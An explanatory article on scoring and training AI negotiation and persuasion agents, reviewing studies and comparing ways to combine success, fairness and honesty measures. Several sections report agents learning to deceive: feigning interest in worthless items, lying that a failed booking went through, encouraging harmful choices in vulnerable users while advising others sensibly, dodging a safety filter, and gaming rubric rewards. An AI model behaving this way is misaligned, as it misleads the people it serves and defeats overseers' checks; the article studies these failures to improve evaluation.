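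The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these people. They then used reinforcement learning to increase the points it won against a fixed copy of itself. They also tried a planning method, in which the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

Some of the resulting agents showed interest in items that were worthless to them and later gave up those items as a "compromise". In one conversation, only the two hats had value to the agent. It first asked for the hats and four books, then offered to take just the hats. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 out of 10.

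Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. They suggested that, because the people in the data were generally honest, a model that only imitates them is unlikely to write a deceptive message, but a model that maximises points will write one if it works. The transcript is weaker evidence of deception, since an agent that simply opens by asking for almost everything would look the same. The person did not do badly either. They got every item that was worthless to the agent, which came to 6 points, and no other deal could have given them more without lowering the agent's score.

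The scores are more informative than the anecdote.

| Agent | Points against the simulated partner | Deals | Points against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The agent with both methods gained almost 3 points over imitation against the partner it had trained with, but it gained nothing against people because more than 40% of its talks with them failed. It often repeatedly rephrased the same demand, which worked on the simulated partner but made people walk away, even though leaving earned them nothing. It also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. Such openings usually came just before the end of a successful talk in the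 training data, so the agent may have copied a sign of agreement without producing agreement, which would be a case of causal Goodhart.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced the failure to the practice partner. The partner was a model that imitated human conversations, and because about 80% of those ended in a deal, it agreed to nearly anything. In one example it accepted a deal worth 0 points to itself. An agent that trains against such a partner never learns that it can lose the deal by asking for too much. When two copies of the standard agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands, and they averaged about 1 point each.

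The researchers varied the agent's reward and its training partner. A selfish agent's reward was its own points, while a fair agent's was its own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two scores, so a 10–6 deal was worth 7 and an 8–8 deal was worth 8. Each kind of agent trained against the imitation model, a trained fair agent or a trained selfish agent. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six agents and rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent.

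| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 4.24 | 3.87 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 4.33 | 3.79 |
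| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 4.23 | 3.87 |

The agents' own points did not differ significantly. Selfish agents won more in the deals they closed but lost that advantage when people walked away. The selfish agent that had practised against another selfish agent did much better than the other two selfish agents, and its human partners earned more than those of any other agent. It had the same reward as the other two, but its practice partner sometimes refused to give in, and it earned nothing if a negotiation reached 20 messages without a deal. Practising against a tough partner prevented most of the lost deals but did not remove all of the ill feeling, as people still liked the fair agents more.

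### Training on profit

Modern language models can mislead without being trained to bargain, but the ones that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested gained nothing from it. The side that knew only its own price limit took between 58% and 70% of the surplus on average against a side that knew both limits, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The researchers think that the informed side's claims weren't convincing enough to change the price, while the informed side itself moved toward the other's opening offer.

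They then trained the small model Qwen3-8B on profit. In each round of bargaining, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The trained side's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero without a deal. The reward had no term for deception. The model attempted each scenario 16 times, and training made the more profitable attempts more likely. A small penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour.

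The table shows the results for two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, against an untrained opponent that knew only its own limit. Prices and gains are shares of the surplus, and honesty is on the researchers' 0–4 scale, where 0 is an outright lie.

| Trained side | Price shift in its favour | Change in its honesty | Change in its average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 | +0.34 |
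| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | +0.37 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 | +0.31 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 | +0.18 |

On the camera's $40 pie, a shift of 0.47 would be worth almost $19. The seller that achieved this shift got an average price slightly above what the buyer could accept, equivalent to selling the camera for $101 to someone who values it at $100, so its buyers would on average have been better off not trading. It also closed 28 percentage points fewer deals than before training, which made its average gain smaller than that of the GRPO seller, which charged less.

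Training made the agents tougher but not more careful. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more trusting of what sellers told them, and this recurred across about ten training runs.

In another version, one model played both buyer and seller and trained against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer talks ended in a deal. According to the paper's main text, self-play reduced the total gain by up to 0.14 of the surplus. The more detailed appendix attributes the 0.14 to the jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and puts the loss in self-play at 0.08. In one self-play setting, the seller gained 0.15 and the buyer lost 0.22, so the seller's improvement came entirely at the buyer's expense and the total gain fell.

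The fall in honesty is harder to interpret than the fall in price. In one pair of conversations about a bag of salt, the untrained and trained sellers both made bland remarks about wanting a fair price. The untrained seller asked for $5.50 and scored 2 for honesty, while the trained one asked for $7.00 and scored 0. Since the seller would accept $4.52, calling $7.00 fair may well be more misleading than calling $5.50 fair, but the wording barely changed. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect higher demands more than additional lies. The size of the drop also depended on how the reward was calculated. The CISPO buyer's honesty fell only half as far when the researchers rewarded raw profit instead of each attempt's rank.

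It also matters that the victims were weak models. A buyer that pays more than its limit fails at the most basic part of its job, and the stronger models that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never exceeded their limits. However, many counterparts in real markets will be people, who don't have written instructions that set a limit.

### Training on approval

A company might try to avoid these problems by rewarding an agent for pleasing its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with simulated users who gave responses a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. At first, it behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios.

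Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to do whatever users rewarded. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In other settings, it agreed with extreme political views, encouraged people tempted by drugs, or left out the risks when someone asked whether to try something harmful.

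In those runs, every simulated user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, which suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice.

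A simple example shows why training would lead there. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns 2. Giving each group what it approves of earns all 100. The extra reward is small, but the score includes no penalty to offset it.

Such behaviour is also easy to miss. An evaluator who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The targeted model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

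Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on those standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the agent learned a subtler tactic that the filter missed and that earned the same approval. The agent talked users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

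The results also held for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No real users took part, partly for ethical reasons, and a real user's vulnerability is rarely as clear as one written into a character description. The researchers cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people are exposed to a milder form of the problem. In that study, training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual questions and code.

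### Winning over an audience

A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) added competition. Two agents each wrote a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the winning messages. A second method, text feedback, also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as claims that the product description didn't support. The study used single messages rather than conversations, but the incentive is the same as a salesperson's.

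The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales figures come from two training methods and the election figures from two models, so only the social media figures come from a single training run. The next table groups the figures by training run. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%.

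| Task, model and method | Gain in win rate | Problem measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, winners only | +6.3 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Sales, Qwen, winners only | +0.1 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
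| Elections, Qwen, winners only | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The case for a trade-off is weakest in sales. A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about 3 more misleading pitches in 1,024. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the check, it flagged as many pitches after training as before. Qwen's pitches became misleading more often but hardly sold better, so deception can't explain its success. Qwen's social media result is much larger and more consistent, but Llama's disinformation fell in the same task while its engagement rose.

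When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't. The study shows that training for popularity often increases false claims, even when the model is instructed to stay truthful. It doesn't establish a fixed rate at which honesty falls as sales rise.

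The gain in sales carried over to people, unlike the gains of Lewis and colleagues' agents. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. The task may explain the difference. Participants choosing between two descriptions had no reason to walk out, and they weren't spending their own money.

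### Is the target at fault, or the optimisation?

Optimising an agent for a score doesn't always make it worse, and there is good evidence that the choice of target matters. Chawla and colleagues trained one agent on a selfish reward and another on a fair one, using the same method and practice partner. The fair agent lost a quarter as many deals as the selfish one and earned at least as many points. Kang and colleagues trained agents on verified joint outcomes, which improved both the plans and the conversations behind them.

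A better target isn't enough if the agent trains with unsuitable partners. The selfish negotiators had identical rewards, but those that never met a stubborn partner learned to demand too much. The bargaining agents also played one-shot games, with no memory of earlier deals with the same counterpart, so a lie could not lose them future business. Repeated rounds might make honesty more profitable, or might just teach agents to lie only to counterparts they don't expect to meet again.

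Stronger optimisation also exposes faults in targets that seemed adequate. The booking agent's filter seemed sensible until the agent learned to get around it during training. Nearly all the models in these experiments were small by current standards, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. A more capable model could find subtler ways to exploit a score, but it might also be better at following an instruction not to.

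Goodhart's law covers only part of the problem. The booking agent is a clear case of it, since the company wanted users to have tickets but its score measured whether they were pleased. But if the camera's owner cares only about money, an agent that lies to sell it for $95 has given her what she wanted. Her profit accurately measures her goal, but that goal leaves out the buyer, so measuring profit more precisely would not protect him.

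When the score is a proxy, a developer can check how much of an improvement is real by using a second measure that is kept out of training. In the earlier example, a second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would put the best of 1,000 versions about 5.8 points above average instead of 16.2. Another LLM judge may not be independent enough, because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. Conversations with real people, or records of refunds and returning customers, are safer. The developer also has to avoid using the second measure to choose the next version, since it would then become a target too.

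## Combining several measures without hiding the trade-offs

The camera's owner has several scores for each agent but has to pick one agent. Agent A, which invents a rival buyer, closes 90% of its negotiations and scores 0.25 for fairness. Agent B closes 80% and scores 1 for fairness. Which is better depends on how much a sale matters compared with an even split. An evaluator who merges the scores into one number is deciding this, knowingly or not.

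### Adding the scores up

The usual method is a weighted sum. If success gets weight w and fairness gets 1 − w, the totals are

Agent A: 0.9w + 0.25(1 − w)

Agent B: 0.8w + (1 − w)

B wins unless w, the weight on success, exceeds about 0.88. Much of this advantage comes from the measures' scales. The agents differ by 0.75 on fairness and only 0.1 on success, so the fairness gap outweighs the success gap at most weights. If the evaluator rescales both measures so that the worse agent gets 0 and the better one gets 1, B wins only when w is below 0.5. PARADISE addressed this problem by standardising its measures and fitting the weights to users' ratings.

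SOTOPIA's overall score, as Chen and colleagues report it, is the plain average of its seven scales. The scales have maximums of 10, 5 or 0, so a character that does everything perfectly gets 5.7. A point also counts the same on every scale, so a character that loses three points for breaking a social rule can offset that loss by learning something new.

A sum of several measures can still reflect only one side's interests. The seller in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains on its own gain, with penalties for failing to reach a deal, malformed messages and long negotiations, but no term that concerns the buyer.

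Interchangeable points do more harm when the score is used for training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model to give medical advice, with a weighted checklist as the reward. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether the case is an emergency, and it is much easier to produce. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

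The researchers could see this weakness without training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could test a sales agent's reward the same way, by inserting an imaginary rival into Agent B's transcripts and checking whether the total drops.

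### Setting a minimum

An evaluator can count any deal won by a false statement as a failure, instead of deducting points for the lie. Agent A's success rate then drops from 90% to zero, because it tells every buyer the lie about the rival, while Agent B's stays at 80%. Suppose Agent C, which sells at $95 by truthfully mentioning a new shutter, also closes 90% of its deals. C keeps its 90% under this rule, whereas the weighted sum of success and fairness gives A and C the same total.

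A minimum standard can reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues count a buyer's deal as a success only if the price is no higher than the buyer's target. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, reached agreement in 97% of talks but met its target in only 2%. Qwen3.8-Flash, using a method that handles each message as a tool call, reached agreement in 91% and met its target in 29%.

Minimum requirements also help in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of its checklist but grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. The model then recovered about a third of what it had lost with the physicians' criteria.

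The way measures are combined affects how much each improvement raises the overall score. For example, a hypothetical agent might be polite in 80% of conversations, honest in 10% and successful in 90%, with the three independent of each other. In an equally weighted average, a ten-point gain in either politeness or honesty raises the score by 3.3 points. If the score is instead the share of conversations that meet all three criteria, the same gain adds 0.9 points for politeness and 7.2 for honesty.

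Grouping solved only part of the problem. The paper's full method, which adds conditions that void a group, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. For general dialogue and writing, however, judges who saw no checklist preferred the model trained on the ordinary weighted sum.

A minimum is also only as reliable as the check that enforces it. If the judge misses one lie in five, A's success rate rises from zero to 18%, and training would favour the lies it misses. Agents can also mislead without breaking the rule, for example by quoting a shop price without mentioning that it includes a lens.

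### Plots and plain tables

A plot with success on one axis and fairness on the other shows both numbers. Suppose Agent D closes 85% of its talks at $90, for a fairness score of 0.5. Among A, B and D, no agent beats another on both measures, so an owner could reasonably choose any of them on these numbers. But D never has the highest weighted sum, because it lies below the straight line between A and B, so a developer who explored the trade-off by trying different weights would never find it.

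The plot shows only the measures on its axes, so A and C appear at the same point despite their other differences. An agent can also be on the frontier because it is extreme on one measure. For example, an agent that closed 91% of its talks at $99 would be on the frontier because no other agent closes more.

A table of separate scores with no total can include honesty, relationships and later effects. Readers must weigh the scores themselves, and they may look only at the row they care about. A developer can influence readers by adding measures that largely overlap. For example, Curhan and colleagues' process and relationship scores are so closely related that listing both can make one strength look like two.

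| Method | What it hides | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Which measure produced the total | Collect easy points to offset a serious fault |
| Minimum standard | How far an agent is above or below the line | Stay just inside the rule, or break it where the check is weak |
| Trade-off plot | Every measure that isn't on an axis | Choose flattering axes, or excel on one and neglect the other |
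| Table with no total | How much each row should count | Add similar rows and leave out bad ones |

It makes sense to first exclude agents that fail minimum standards for honesty and avoiding harmful deals, then show the remaining agents' scores side by side. If agent D is honest, the owner can choose among B, C and D.

### A total fitted to people's choices

Weights don't have to be guesses. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, derived them from human judgements. In their test, AgoraBench, language models bargain in nine market settings, some with a monopoly seller or payment by instalments. The MERIT metric scores the buyer on three things:

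- consumer surplus: (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)
- negotiation power: (first asking price − price) / (first asking price − seller's cost)
- acquisition ratio: how similar the item bought is to the item wanted, with 1 for an exact match

The researchers showed 180 online workers 20 pairs of negotiations each and asked which was better for the buyer. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference d between two scores into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d) that someone prefers the first negotiation. The weights that best explained the workers' choices, scaled to add up to 3, were

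MERIT = 1.01 · surplus + 0.88 · negotiation power + 1.10 · acquisition ratio

On a standard measure of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 and profit alone scored 0.68.

Oh and colleagues, not the workers, set the score for a failed negotiation at 0, which penalizes failure heavily. Suppose the camera's seller first asks for $120. A buyer whose limit is $100 gains nothing by paying that much, but he scores 1.40 because he got the right item and talked the price down. If he walks away, he also gains nothing, but he scores 0.

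The effect appears in a comparison of three methods with GPT-5.1 as the buyer. ReAct prompts the model to reason before each message. OG-Narrator raises its offers on a fixed schedule from half the budget to all of it. The third method puts the MERIT formula in the prompt and tells the model to maximise it.

| Method | Deals closed | Average price | Profit per attempt | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
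| ReAct | 99.6% | $278.60 | $22.50 | 1.849 |
| OG-Narrator | 50.4% | $184.70 | $25.10 | 1.423 |
| MERIT in the prompt | 99.1% | $270.10 | $30.70 | 2.027 |

OG-Narrator closed about half as many deals as ReAct but earned more per attempt, even with failed negotiations counted as zero profit. Someone who buys goods to resell should therefore prefer OG-Narrator here, although ReAct has the higher MERIT score. The average prices are less informative because they cover only completed deals, and OG-Narrator may have closed more of the cheap ones.

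Putting MERIT in the prompt raised the buyer's profit as well as the score, so the metric is useful to buyers. But the extra profit came from the sellers. Compared with ReAct, the deal rate barely changed, while the average price fell by $8.50 and the buyer's profit rose by $8.20. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the buyer, the price fell by $13.50 and the profit rose by the same amount.

MERIT reaches its maximum when the buyer pays exactly the seller's cost, which leaves the seller with no profit. The workers judged only from the buyer's perspective, so their choices couldn't account for the seller's interests. The metric also has no term for honesty, and buyers' scores rose by about 0.10 on average in markets that allowed deception. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their study centres on the buyer and that such tests could encourage lying.

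The negotiation power term can even give the buyer a higher score for paying more. He scores 2.21 on MERIT if the camera's seller opens at $200 and settles for $85, but 2.20 if she opens at $120 and settles for $80. Similarly, the simulated buyers in Takenami and colleagues' study were happier after a high opening price.

### Rewarding the relationship during training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, made the relationship part of the reward itself. Their agents practised social situations, such as getting a friend to play faster in a board game without offending him. After each turn, a language model scores the agent's message on six dimensions:

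- goal advancement
- strategic positioning, or choice of tactic
- relational attunement, or tact toward the other person
- persona consistency, or staying in character
- contextual coherence
- turn quality, such as being concise and natural

For each dimension, the model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria suited to that moment, and the agent's score is the share it passes. The model also sets the weights, emphasising coherence, character and rapport in early turns and the goal in middle turns, then balancing closing the matter with preserving the relationship in late turns. The agent receives a reward of 0.3 times the weighted score each turn and a separate reward for the outcome at the end.

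The small model Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal in 52.3% of conversations after training, up from 42.3%, averaged over four counterparts. Its score for relationship change, which an LLM judge rates from −1 to 1, rose from 0.311 to 0.358. Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four trained models and four sets of scenarios.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed or altered. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results with GPT-5.5 as the counterpart.

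| Training reward | Goal achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| All six dimensions, equal fixed weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |

Training on the outcome alone did not harm relationships, but it barely changed the agent, so this is little reassurance. The version without relational attunement became much better at reaching its goals, but its relationship score fell below the untrained model's. Including relational attunement prevented that damage without lowering goal achievement. A second training run might give somewhat different figures, but the drop from 0.516 to 0.401 is large compared with the variation between repeated evaluations.

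The evidence on changing weights is less clear. They beat equal weights here, but *Sotopia-RL* (2025) found a plain average of several dimensions effective and robust. Changing weights are also harder to audit, because nobody can say in advance how much a rude remark will lower the agent's score.

Rewarding every turn creates another risk, that an agent can earn more by prolonging a conversation than by achieving its goal. Suppose success is worth 1 and, as in the paper, each later turn's reward counts for 5% less. An agent that succeeds on turn 5 and meets every criterion along the way earns about 2.2. One that talks for 20 turns, passes 60% of its criteria and never achieves the goal earns about 2.3. Since goal achievement rose, the trained agents evidently didn't just prolong conversations, but a developer should check for such loopholes before training.

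A relationship reward may also conflict with an agent's duty to its principal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes a different method, also called SocialRL, that trains agents for the principal's gain. The paper reports that friendly models often gave up contested positions after little resistance. After training, 78% of buyers' opening offers were below target, compared with 3% before. Tact matters more for keeping a friend than for haggling on a principal's behalf, so a single set of weights won't suit both.

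### Keeping some measures out of training

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the score on a training checklist is bound to go up, and therefore uses other judges that never saw the checklist to grade the answers.

Relationship scores are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy among the biases of LLM judges that training can exploit. A fairness score computed from prices is harder to fake, but an agent can still raise it at its principal's expense.

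The version of SocialRL without relational attunement shows that leaving relationships out of training isn't a good solution either. A developer can instead let an LLM judge reward tact during training and reserve the buyers' own answers and return rate for evaluation.

The check should use different criteria as well as a different judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific checklists and had three stronger models re-mark the answers. With a weak training judge, the share of newly earned medical credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong training judge, though, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Re-marking against the checklist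 exposed the training judge's mistakes but couldn't detect problems the checklist didn't cover.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the agent every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the developer should stop training and read the transcripts. A training judge that is always too generous can't explain this divergence, because it would raise all its scores by the same amount.

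### A minimum report for one agent

The report below is for Agent A, with invented figures. The evaluator should mark every measure that the developer used in training.

| What to report | Agent A | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed when a deal was possible | 90% | Run scenarios with known price limits and record how each talk ended |
| Deals closed when no deal should happen | 0% | Include scenarios where the two limits don't overlap |
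| Average turns | 4 | Count all talks, including failed ones |
| Owner's gain per negotiation | $31.50 | Subtract her limit from the price, with failed talks as zero |
| Buyer's share of the pie | 12.5% | Compute it for each deal, and count deals that harm either side separately |
| Talks with a false statement | 100% | Give an LLM judge the private instructions and have people check a sample |
| Possible deals closed without a false statement | 0% | Recount the first row, treating deals won by a lie as failures |
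| Relationship rating, before and after learning the truth | 5.8, then 2.0 | Give human buyers the questionnaire twice, correcting any false statements in between |
| Buyers who return | 20% | Track real customers for a fixed period |
| Deals closed with human buyers | 75% | Repeat a smaller set of the scenarios with people |

A report should give the number of talks behind each percentage. With 100 talks per agent, the gap between A's 90% and B's 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 20 points. If the true gap were 20 points, B would score higher on the original weighted sum only if w were below 0.79. If there were no gap, B would score higher at any w below 1.

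Some rows have to change for other tasks. A charity could replace the money rows with the average donation, and a support service could replace them with the follow-up measures of distress and coping.
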